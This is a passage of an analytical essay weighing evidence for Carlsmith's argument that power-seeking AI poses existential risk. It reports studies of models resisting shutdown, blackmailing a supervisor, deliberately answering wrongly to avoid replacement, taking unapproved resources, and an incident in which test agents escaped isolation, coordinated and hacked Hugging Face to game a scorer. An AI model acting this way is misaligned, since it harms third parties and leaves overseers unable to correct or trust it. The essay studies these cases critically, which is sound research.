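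Random error is also easier to reduce. When the researchers averaged several answers to a question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Averaging ten answers from the system that ordered 80 and 100 boxes would cut its variance from 100 to 10, and its error-incoherence from 50% to about 9%. An agent can't average actions it can't undo, as Hägele and colleagues point out, but it could still compare several plans before acting on one.

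### Dangerous plans that only sometimes occur

Suppose a system makes a careful attempt to copy itself to an outside server on 1% of its runs and behaves well on the rest. If we score an attempt as 1 and good behavior as 0, the target is 0 and the system's average is 0.01. Its bias² is 0.01² = 0.0001, and its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Error-incoherence is therefore 99%, even if every attempt follows a coherent plan.

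The measure compares different runs, but execution coherence, in Carlsmith's sense, concerns what happens within a single run. Even if a large share of the error across runs is random, some runs could still contain dangerous plans.

Such plans can be dangerous even if they usually fail. If the system attempts one in 1% of runs and 1% of attempts succeed, 10,000 runs will include about 100 attempts, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. But on average, 99 attempts would fail before the first success, which would give people plenty of warning if they could see the failures and respond.

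Randomness is a greater obstacle to plans that need several copies of a system to cooperate. If a plan requires ten copies to misbehave at the same time, and each does so independently on 1% of its runs, the chance that all ten do is one in 10²⁰. Copies that communicate or receive similar inputs wouldn't be independent, so the real chance could be far higher. Still, permanently disempowering humanity would probably take many systems or a very long effort, so inconsistency between runs counts more against premise 5 than against premise 4.

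### Agents that run for a long time

Studies of goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal, come closest to measuring execution coherence. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes agents assigned to maximize a hedge fund's profits in a simulated stock market. Recent agents held to this goal well under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift instead of returning to the assigned goal.

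An agent that drifts from its assigned goal may stop doing what its developers want, but drift would also make it hard for the agent to keep up a long deception. As agents get better at keeping to assigned goals, developers can rely less on drift to protect against deception.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes commitment drift, in which an agent loses its intention, from binding drift, in which it keeps the intention but loses track of what the intention is about. For example, an agent that has to back up a payroll database might forget to make the backup, or it might copy the wrong database. Written notes could help with both, but an agent with a secret plan would risk exposure by writing them.

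How often agents finish long plans also depends on how their lapses are distributed. An agent with an independent 1% chance of a lapse at each step almost never completes a thousand-step plan. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that errors in practice are correlated, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. Suppose an agent never lapses in half of its runs and has a 2% chance of lapsing at each step in the other half. Its average chance of a lapse at the first step is still 1%, but it completes about half of its thousand-step plans.

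## Laboratory tests of power-seeking and what they count as

An agent can do its assigned work for a long time without trying to gain power. To find out whether it would try if given the opportunity, researchers put models in situations where they could avoid shutdown, take extra resources or escape a restriction, and record what the models do. Whether the recorded behavior counts as power-seeking depends on the researchers' definition.

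Rose Hadshar's 2023 paper *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals. For example, an agent that earned points for hitting targets in a boat race drove in circles to collect them, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, instead of heading for the finish. But Hadshar found no convincing case of an AI system seeking power in the real world. Language models sometimes wrote that they wanted resources or power, but they may only have been imitating their training data. Several of the researchers Hadshar interviewed said that empirical evidence was only a small part of their reasons for concern, so its absence did little to reassure them.

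### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025, Anthropic published a set of experiments called "Agentic Misalignment". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the best-known one. A Claude 4 model could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown.

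By Carlsmith's definition, the threat was an active effort to keep power, and presumably nobody at Anthropic had trained the model to make it. It is harder to say whether the threat came from bad objectives. Zhang, Li and colleagues note in *SurvAIval* (2026) that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the samples in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in an evaluation. This could mean that tests understate the danger, because models behave better when they notice that they are being tested. But the researchers didn't assign these statements at random, and the model may also have played its part in the story more fully in the samples in which it called the scene real.

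*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran two of the published scenarios on other models. Every model refused to pass confidential files to a competitor. In the blackmail scenario, the models refused or ran out of space partway through what looked like a refusal. These models may be better behaved or may have learned to refuse this much-discussed story. *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

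### Shutdown in the middle of a math test

Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, ran a simpler experiment. Thirteen models were given a series of math problems and had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a message saying that the next request would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

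An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other". *Existential Indifference* (2026) cites a rate of 97% despite explicit instructions not to interfere. The difference may come from the instruction's wording or position, since Zhang and colleagues report that its position in the prompt affected how often models sabotaged the shutdown.

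The user had asked the models both to finish the problems and to shut down. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda asked whether models were simply unsure which instruction took priority. They rebuilt the test and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Instructions to the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
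| No advance warning about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and here is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No advance warning, and shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The clarified instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. The 7% figure overstates Gemini's resistance, because Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The third version changed both the priority of the shutdown and the explanation of how to comply, so the rise from 84% to 100% doesn't show how much each change contributed.

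Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the behavior better than a survival drive does. The fourth row supports their conclusion well, since even the prospect of being wiped made no difference. But instrumental convergence doesn't require a survival drive. It predicts that a system will avoid shutdown while staying on helps with its task and stop avoiding it once the task is done, which fits the last row. The ambiguity explanation predicts the same thing. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could keep the conflicting instructions but make staying on useless, for example by telling the model that its answers will be deleted either way.

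In the discussion of Google DeepMind's results, one side distinguished a model that avoids shutdown to finish its current task from one that has acquired a general tendency to preserve itself. They argued that the experiment gave no evidence of the general tendency, and that users could control the task-driven behavior by stating their priorities clearly. The other side replied that a model without the general tendency would be about as dangerous if it worked out in every session that staying on would help with its task. They disagreed mainly about whether people will be able to control capable systems with constraints written in plain language.

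Thorstad thinks these results barely support the claim that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The test was a single math task that involved no serious harm, and he thinks most of the problem lay with Grok 4. But that last point holds only for models instructed to allow shutdown, because o3 and GPT-5 also resisted when they had no such instruction.

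### Lessons from ape language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimp named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and many people took this as evidence of real linguistic ability. The excitement faded after psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimp, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

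Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in studies of AI, including reliance on anecdotes. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to get help with a CAPTCHA. People who tell it often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing.

Another fault is the lack of control conditions. A model that is told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better may waver between them. Summerfield and colleagues argue that this is formally the same as wavering between finishing a task and shutting down, yet nobody would call wavering over desserts a threat to humanity. They are right that wavering alone is poor evidence of a survival drive, but a system that wavers over shutting down is harder to stop, whatever the cause.

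They also object to describing models as "willing" to do harm or as "pretending" to be aligned. An actor can play a gangster convincingly without having a gangster's desires. A report in Fortune (2026) shows how easily such language spreads. When University of California researchers found that models acted to preserve other models, they suggested that the cause was an aversion to harming other agents, or perhaps "something resembling AI solidarity". The report also mentions the simpler possibility that the models were reproducing patterns from human writing.

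People who run these experiments reply that a stress test is meant to find counterexamples. If a company implies that its model never blackmails anyone, one contrived case is enough to refute it, with no control group. Summerfield and colleagues object that the blackmail scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, but its designers had presented it as a stress test from the start. Defenders of mentalistic language answer that nobody can define deception without mentioning beliefs. They add that if a model plays a character, the goals of the character that users normally meet matter for safety.

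These are fair replies, but Carlsmith's argument needs more than proof that a behavior can occur. Premise 4 depends on how often deployed systems seek power and how much damage they do, and premises 3 and 4 both depend on why systems seek power. Experiments need controls to answer these questions.

### Changing one thing at a time

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) explains how a missing control can mislead researchers. Suppose they threaten a model with replacement, see no misbehavior, and adjust the scenario until some appears. If they then remove the threat, misbehavior will probably fall even if the threat had nothing to do with it, because they chose a scenario that produced misbehavior with the threat present. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* also warns that conflicting directives can produce behavior that seems to reflect a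 motive but comes from the setup.

To limit this, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on random combinations of conditions. They varied 12 features of 11 workplace scenarios and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. In one scenario, a model sorting messages for a chief executive could suppress a recommendation to discontinue the model. Six of the features were "strategic", meaning they affected what a goal-directed system stood to gain or lose, such as a threat to the AI or the prospect of human review. The other six included the date and explicit instructions to avoid misaligned behavior. The two groups explained about equal shares of the changes in behavior, and the strategic share showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

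One strategic feature, whether the forbidden action would work, had only a small effect. This is some evidence against the idea that models misbehave for the sake of results, which Carlsmith's argument depends on. However, the scenarios often indicated only subtly whether the action would work, and models may have missed it.

Järviniemi and colleagues call the behavior "unsanctioned" and avoid "misaligned", which would imply that the model's values differ from people's. In one scenario, recent Claude models failed to send an email the user had requested when the request conflicted with their stated goal, but often because they first asked for clarification. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the same study, goes further and says the results support reading earlier incidents as partly "genuine misalignment". "Unsanctioned" is the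 safer word, because asking a question before sending a contentious email is a sensible response to such a conflict.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, made the comparison that the shutdown test lacked. They gave ten models ordinary technical jobs with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. For instance, a model that had to keep cloud services running on too small a budget could take credits from another team without approval. The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those.

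When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it in about 8% of runs if it was useful and about 0.5% if it was useless. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210, while telling models that success was critical had no effect. In one task with the official route blocked, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

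This is good evidence of modest goal pursuit, in which a model takes resources because they help with its current task, but not of goals beyond that task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct sign of coherent strategic planning against users. The total also includes 18 runs in which the rules permitted the shortcut, so the behavior in those runs wasn't clearly unintended.

### Self-preservation, whatever the reason

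Zhang and colleagues say an agent shows self-preservation if it acts to block, postpone or undo a decision to shut it down, replace it, limit it or retrain it, "whatever its reason". They tested 15 models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gave the agent a decision about itself. Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

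A definition based on behavior is easier to apply, but it groups very different acts together. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed self-preservation in 61% of its episodes, and in 43% of those episodes it handed the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the person had already delegated the decision, but they accept that deferring can be reasonable. Excluding all these cases would lower the model's rate to about 35%.

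Matched pairs of scenarios give a better idea of what the agents were protecting:

| Situation | Rate | Comparison | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high test score would get the agent replaced and deleted, and it answers wrongly on purpose | 24% | The score has no such consequence | 5% |
| The agent has to uninstall itself and delete its memory, which holds a clinic's only copy of some notes | 54% | The memory holds no such notes | 10% |
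| A cost cut would remove the agent | 51% | The cost cut would remove an ordinary tool | 64% |

In the first pair, the agent seems to be protecting itself. In the second, most of the resistance seems to protect the clinic, and the third suggests that some agents resist cuts in general. All three would look much the same if only the headline rate were reported.

Self-preservation also blocked the outcome less often when the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, in 12% of episodes rather than 24%. The share of episodes in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. Ambiguous instructions alone can't easily explain this, so the explanation for the math test probably doesn't cover every case. But stated reasons can differ from real ones, and the simulated person stayed silent after handing over the decision,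 which a real employer might not do.

### One result under three definitions

The second version of Google DeepMind's experiment shows how much depends on the definition. Gemini had advance notice that it must comply with a shutdown message, and in 160 of 1,000 runs it did something else first. Those 160 runs could count as three different things, each of which requires more evidence than the one before:

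| Definition | Further evidence required |
|---|---|
| Unintended behavior | What the user wanted, and how large a departure counts |
| Behavior due to faulty objectives | That the model understood the situation and gave the user's wishes too little weight |
| Planned pursuit of power | That the model also chose to keep running, or to gain control, because this would serve its objectives |

The rate is 16% if any departure from immediate compliance counts as unintended, but lower if a quick look at the files before complying counts as harmless.

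It is harder to show that the model had a faulty objective. In 89% of the 160 runs, or about 142, the model's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compared this to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking the key will end the game may assume that the warning is another puzzle. A model that acts on that mistake resembles Carlsmith's automated trader, which loses money because of a false belief, not a bad goal. Excluding those runs leaves about 18 of 1,000 runs, or 1.8%. The figure is rough because a model can wonder whether something is a puzzle without believing it, and in some of the remaining 18 runs the model may have misunderstood in a different way.

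*Model Incrimination* starts from the same difficulty, that confusion can produce the same act as bad intent, and proposes a procedure that begins by listing possible causes. According to *Why Did My Model Do That?*, changing the prompt or setting is the most effective way to check these causes, but it can be hard to tell what a change has altered. For example, the clarified shutdown instructions removed an ambiguity but also made the order more emphatic, and a model that cared slightly too much about finishing its tasks might comply because of the emphasis.

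The third definition could apply to none of the runs or to many of them, and the published figures don't show which. When Gemini failed to comply, it reasoned that it needed to complete the task or avoid losing its progress. That is reasoning about means and ends, but a model can save its answers without having a goal of staying on afterward. Evidence of planned power-seeking would include resistance that disappears when staying on is useless, repeated attempts after a first one fails, and efforts to keep control that go beyond the task.

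Even a clear laboratory case of self-preservation would involve a model keeping itself running a little longer in a simulation. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to run a test that would score highly for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test would give the system a real opportunity to cause harm.

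## Incidents and company risk reports

In July 2026, OpenAI accidentally gave some of its agents a real opportunity to cause harm. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit a given security flaw in software. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. Instead, hundreds of them got online, worked together, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

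OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and reasoning for six days. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report is unusually detailed, but the records were too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. Other copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

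### From an impossible task to an attack

Each agent had to retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag, by using the flaw named in its instructions. ExploitGym estimates that this is impossible for 30–40% of the target programs, though the tasks were meant to be solvable. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some discovered they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, and about 1,200 agents eventually used it this way.

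According to METR, the agents worked out within hours how to generate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check *how* they got the flag. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI hadn't included.

They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents joined the attack, using login credentials that people had left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also copied private data and code. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13.

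### What Carlsmith's definitions imply

The attack was clearly unintended. The instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw, and many agents recognized that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope" but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

On June 27, OpenAI staff learned that agents in an earlier run were using the software store as a message board, and they decided that the run didn't have to stop. Their decision doesn't make the behavior intended, because Carlsmith counts behavior as unintended even when a developer expects it and goes ahead anyway.

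The agents collected credentials and administrator access because these would help them, so they were also trying to gain power in Carlsmith's sense. They planned, and they understood what the access would let them do. It is less clear whether they had "advanced capabilities". Carlsmith lists hacking as a relevant task but requires a system to outperform the best humans at such tasks, and neither METR nor OpenAI compared the agents with the best human hackers.

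The answer may also depend on what counts as the system. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Carlsmith allows a planner to consist of several parts, so one could treat the whole group as a single APS system even if none of its members qualified. Großmann argues that aligned individuals don't necessarily form an aligned group. He cites a study by Shen and colleagues (2026) in which organizations of AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but performed worse on ethical criteria.

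### A bad objective, fixation or imitation

To count as misaligned behavior, the attack also has to come from problems with the agents' objectives. The agents' false belief about the scorer helps explain why they attacked Hugging Face, much as a false belief leads Carlsmith's automated trader to do damage, but it doesn't explain why they were willing to cheat. If they had known that the scorer checked only the flag, most of them would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face, but they would probably still have submitted flags that they had obtained by cheating, against their instructions.

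The agents also don't seem to have thought that the attack was part of the test. METR searched a sample of the records and found no agent that reached this conclusion, although a similar possibility came up in many of Google DeepMind's shutdown runs.

OpenAI at first described the behavior as a kind of fixation. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company said its models had become "hyperfocused" and gone to "extreme lengths" to obtain the test solution. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* similarly describes an agent that pursued its objective much further than researchers intended. By Carlsmith's definition, such a fixation is one way of having a bad objective, though it sounds milder. A system whose objectives give so much weight to passing a test that its user's limits barely count has a problem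 with those objectives, as Garfinkel's planner does when it walks through fire exits.

The agents' fixation on their own tasks doesn't explain everything they did. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but give the others useful information. One had a very large budget left and worried about giving up its chance of success. Other agents urged it on, and it decided: "Sacrifice rational." A drive for self-preservation doesn't easily explain this behavior. But it is weaker evidence of altruism than it looks, because many volunteers believed the scorer would fail them anyway.

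The remaining explanation is that agents joined because others had. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. Participation rose quickly from about 20% once one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Agents would behave this way if they were copying their peers, but also if they were waiting until the plan looked likely to work.

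METR had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents expressed around the time they joined. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
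| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures suggest that imitation mattered less than the hope of passing the test, but METR didn't check the classifications carefully, and an agent can follow a crowd without mentioning it. OpenAI had trained the internal research model behind most of the attack to persist and to collaborate with other agents. An agent trained this way might have taken another agent's request as a legitimate instruction. Its behavior would then be partly a mistake about whom to obey, which is harder to classify as a bad objective.

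The best overall explanation is still that the agents had a bad objective in Carlsmith's broad sense. They knew about the limits and gave them too little weight, whether to raise their own scores or one another's. But the evidence is mostly about passing a test, and gives little reason to think the agents wanted lasting control over anything.

Some of them also had scruples. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, using an email account it had no right to use. A third agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the second agent dropped it, even though the group was breaking into computer systems at the time. Carlsmith suggested that developers with good control over an AI's inhibitions could block most routes to power at once. OpenAI evidently didn't have that control,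 since the agents' inhibitions blocked an email but not a large hacking campaign.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving the same agents solvable tasks, removing the message board, or telling the agents how the scorer worked. METR couldn't run such experiments on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it after the incident. METR's investigation also didn't cover how training had produced the behavior.

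### How OpenAI and METR use the word

METR calls events like this one "misalignment incidents", a label that doesn't require settling the cause. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behavior from the previous six months. The framework covers new ways of acting without authorization and of coordinating with other models, among other behaviors, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behaviour, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026).

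METR had already counted 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a report published that May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes them as cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a test environment or making up results.

Großmann notes that both organizations count unauthorized, deceptive or otherwise unintended behavior as misalignment whether or not it does any harm. Carlsmith's definition doesn't require harm either, but it does require a problem with the system's objectives. METR's count is closer to this requirement because the word "deliberately" excludes honest mistakes. The phrase "unexpected or concerning" is much broader and could include behavior that turns out to have an innocent explanation.

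The broader standard is sensible for reporting incidents. If a company had to show that an AI system had a bad objective before disclosing anything, it would disclose very little, and outsiders couldn't investigate the cause. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, rightly treats a flag as a reason to review an agent's actions, not as proof that the agent acted contrary to its instructions.

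Using reported incidents as evidence for premises 3 and 4 raises two problems. Some of the incidents may have come from confusion or ambiguous instructions, and Carlsmith's definition excludes such cases. A total of 44 incidents also doesn't show how often agents misbehave, because the rate depends on the number of runs and on how many incidents went unnoticed.

### What one attack can show about practical alignment

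If bad objectives caused the attack, the agents that took part were not practically PS-aligned, since a single case is enough to rule that out. This holds even though OpenAI never intended to release the main model and had switched off some of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards for the test.

Premise 4 concerns deployed systems that cause around $1 trillion in damage, and neither METR nor OpenAI reports anything close to that.

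The incident also doesn't give a general rate of misbehavior. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were 20,000, the 700 attackers would be 3.5% of them, whereas over 90% of the agents that had spent several hours on the message board took part in the attack. The difference illustrates how much practical alignment depends on a system's surroundings, which for some agents included an impossible task and several hundred other attackers.

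Developers can respond by changing those surroundings or by blocking harmful actions. If OpenAI removed the message board and the impossible tasks, the same model might never receive an input that led it to seek power, so it might become practically PS-aligned. Blocking its actions wouldn't have this effect, because an active attempt to gain power still counts as power-seeking when a filter stops it. OpenAI says that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the behavior as unsafe. This suggests that the guardrails would limit the harm these models could do in ordinary use, but it isn't evidence that the models are aligned.

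The incident gives some support to premise 3, which compares aligned systems with misaligned ones that look attractive enough to deploy. OpenAI had deliberately made the main model persistent, and concluded in its report that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. Persistence makes agents useful for long projects, but it also made these agents harder to stop when a task was impossible. But this is only one case, and OpenAI may find a way to train persistent models that respect limits.

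The attack also weakens the objection to premise 5 that independent copies of a model will rarely misbehave together. These agents weren't independent, because they could read each other's messages and recruit one another. On July 19, after most of the original agents had stopped, agents running a different OpenAI model found material the earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access to the software store. A long effort to gain power may therefore not require any single agent to stick to a plan for long.

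However, people regained control. OpenAI missed early warnings and didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until July 20, a week after the attack ended, but it then stopped the tests and shut down the main model within days. METR found that agents often tried to get around automated security checks but rarely reasoned about hiding from people. None of them tried to alert people to the attack, either. A group of agents trying to keep power would presumably have tried harder to avoid human attention.

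### Low risk without proof of alignment

Companies also publish assessments of whether their models could cause a catastrophe. According to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026* considers catastrophic risks from misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", but thought the evidence could still support the earlier rating.

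The risk can be low even if nobody has shown that the models are aligned, because it depends both on whether a model would attempt something catastrophic and on whether it would succeed. If one model has a 30% chance of having goals that would lead it to try, and an attempt would have a 0.1% chance of success, the risk is 0.03%. A more capable model with a 0.3% chance of having such goals and a 10% chance of success poses the same risk. But if later versions of both were just as likely to have such goals and could succeed half the time, the risk would rise to 15% for the first and only 0.15% for the second.

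A low rating alone doesn't show which kind of model a company has. In terms of the six premises, limited capabilities are a reason to doubt that current models are dangerous APS systems or could disempower humanity, but not a reason to think that practical PS-alignment is easy to achieve. Someone who accepts premise 3 can therefore agree that today's risk is low.

Outside reviewers can check whether a company's argument supports its risk rating. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concerns an earlier report, from February 2026. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, which also saw unpublished Anthropic material, found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. That doesn't show that the conclusion was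 false.

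## Probability estimates under different definitions

Two people can both call a risk "low" when one means 0.01% and the other means 5%. Carlsmith gives a number for every premise, so readers can see where they disagree with him and ask whether the disagreement is about AI or about words. His 2021 figures, each of which assumes that the earlier premises are true, were:

| Premise | Probability | Main reason for doubt |
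|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | 65% | AI progress may be slower than he expects |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | specialized systems that don't plan may do most of the work |
| 3. Alignment Difficulty | 40% | training and testing may remove most misaligned power-seeking |
| 4. Power-Seeking | 65% | smaller failures may prompt people to act in time |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | $1 trillion of damage is far from total loss of control |
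| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | the future that AI systems create might be a good one |

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises is about 5.1%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six, such as those caused by power-seeking systems that don't meet the APS definition. When he raised his total to above 10% in May 2022, he gave no new figures for the premises.

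He asks readers to treat his numbers as tentative. His low-end figures for the premises multiply to about 1% and his high-end figures to about 40%. His central estimate varies between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

Premise 3 would presumably get more than 40% if it concerned *full* PS-alignment, which Carlsmith expects to be harder to achieve than *practical* PS-alignment.

### Twelve reviewers

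Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to estimate the same premises. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a page that Carlsmith maintains, collects the twelve sets of answers below (all in percent):

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | above 77 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
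| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | no answer | 2 |
| Anonymous 1, a software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
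| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous 2, a computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | no answer | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The highest total is almost four million times the lowest. (Soares and Kokotajlo both gave totals higher than the product of their premises, for reasons that come up below.)

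Four of the twelve reviewers questioned the definitions. Garfinkel was wary of the concept of objectives. Thorstad wanted a clearer account of agentic planning and of how much strategic awareness the argument requires. Lifland also found strategic awareness unclear, and the second anonymous reviewer had doubts about the definition of APS systems. Three of the four gave low overall probabilities, but Lifland's was 30%, one of the highest, which suggests that doubts about the definitions were not what made reviewers skeptical.

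In his review for Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel gave premise 3 a probability of 15%, an estimate that depended on how he interpreted "PS-misaligned". He was a little unsure what counted, since some cases might be mild or benign, and he assumed some minimum level of seriousness. He also thought it was still an open question how natural a failure catastrophic power-seeking would be. He wasn't sure whether a dangerous AI system is more like a plane that crashes, which happens unless engineers work hard to prevent it, or like trousers that explode, which no sensible way of making trousers would produce.

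The first anonymous reviewer, an engineer, gave premise 3 a probability of 80% and premise 4 a probability of 10%, while Garfinkel gave them 15% and 50%. The probability that both premises hold, given the first two, is nearly the same, at 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% for the reviewer and 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5% for Garfinkel. They may have had much the same expectations and drawn the line between premises 3 and 4 in different places. The similarity may also be a coincidence, because the reviewer was optimistic about warning shots (early failures that alert people to the danger), and that optimism concerns how people will respond, not how the premises are defined.

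### Widening the definition of misalignment

By Carlsmith's estimates, premise 3 would be true in 40 of 100 hypothetical futures in which premises 1 and 2 hold, and misaligned systems would do at least $1 trillion of damage in 26 of those 40 (65%).

Now suppose we widen the definition of misaligned power-seeking to include pettier cases, such as an agent making an unauthorized backup of itself, and premise 3 becomes true in 80 futures. In the 40 extra futures, developers struggle to prevent petty misconduct, but the damage never comes near $1 trillion. That much damage still occurs in 26 futures, but now out of 80, so the probability of premise 4 falls to 32.5%.

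| | Narrow definition | Wide definition | Wide for premise 3, narrow for premise 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 3 | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Premise 4, given premise 3 | 65% | 32.5% | 65% |
| Futures with $1 trillion of damage | 26 | 26 | 52 |
| Total for all six premises | 5.1% | 5.1% | 10.3% |

Relabeling alone does not distort the risk estimate, because P(3) × P(4 | 3) is the probability that both premises are true. The estimate in the last column doubles without any new evidence about AI because it combines the 80% from people who count petty misconduct with the 65% from people who don't.

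The correction may have to be made at a later premise. If petty incidents added up to $1 trillion in damage in 13 of the extra futures, premise 4 would be true in 39 of 80 futures, or about 49%. But nobody loses control of anything in those 13 futures, so the probability of premise 5 would have to fall from 40% to about 27%, and the overall probability would again be 5.1%.

One person could make this mistake by accepting premise 3 because minor lapses are almost inevitable, and then adopting Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4. Averaging a group's answers to each premise separately can produce a smaller error of the same kind. If one forecaster uses the narrow definition and another the wide one, both arrive at 5.1%. But their answers average 60% for premise 3 and 48.75% for premise 4, and using those averages gives a total of 5.8%.

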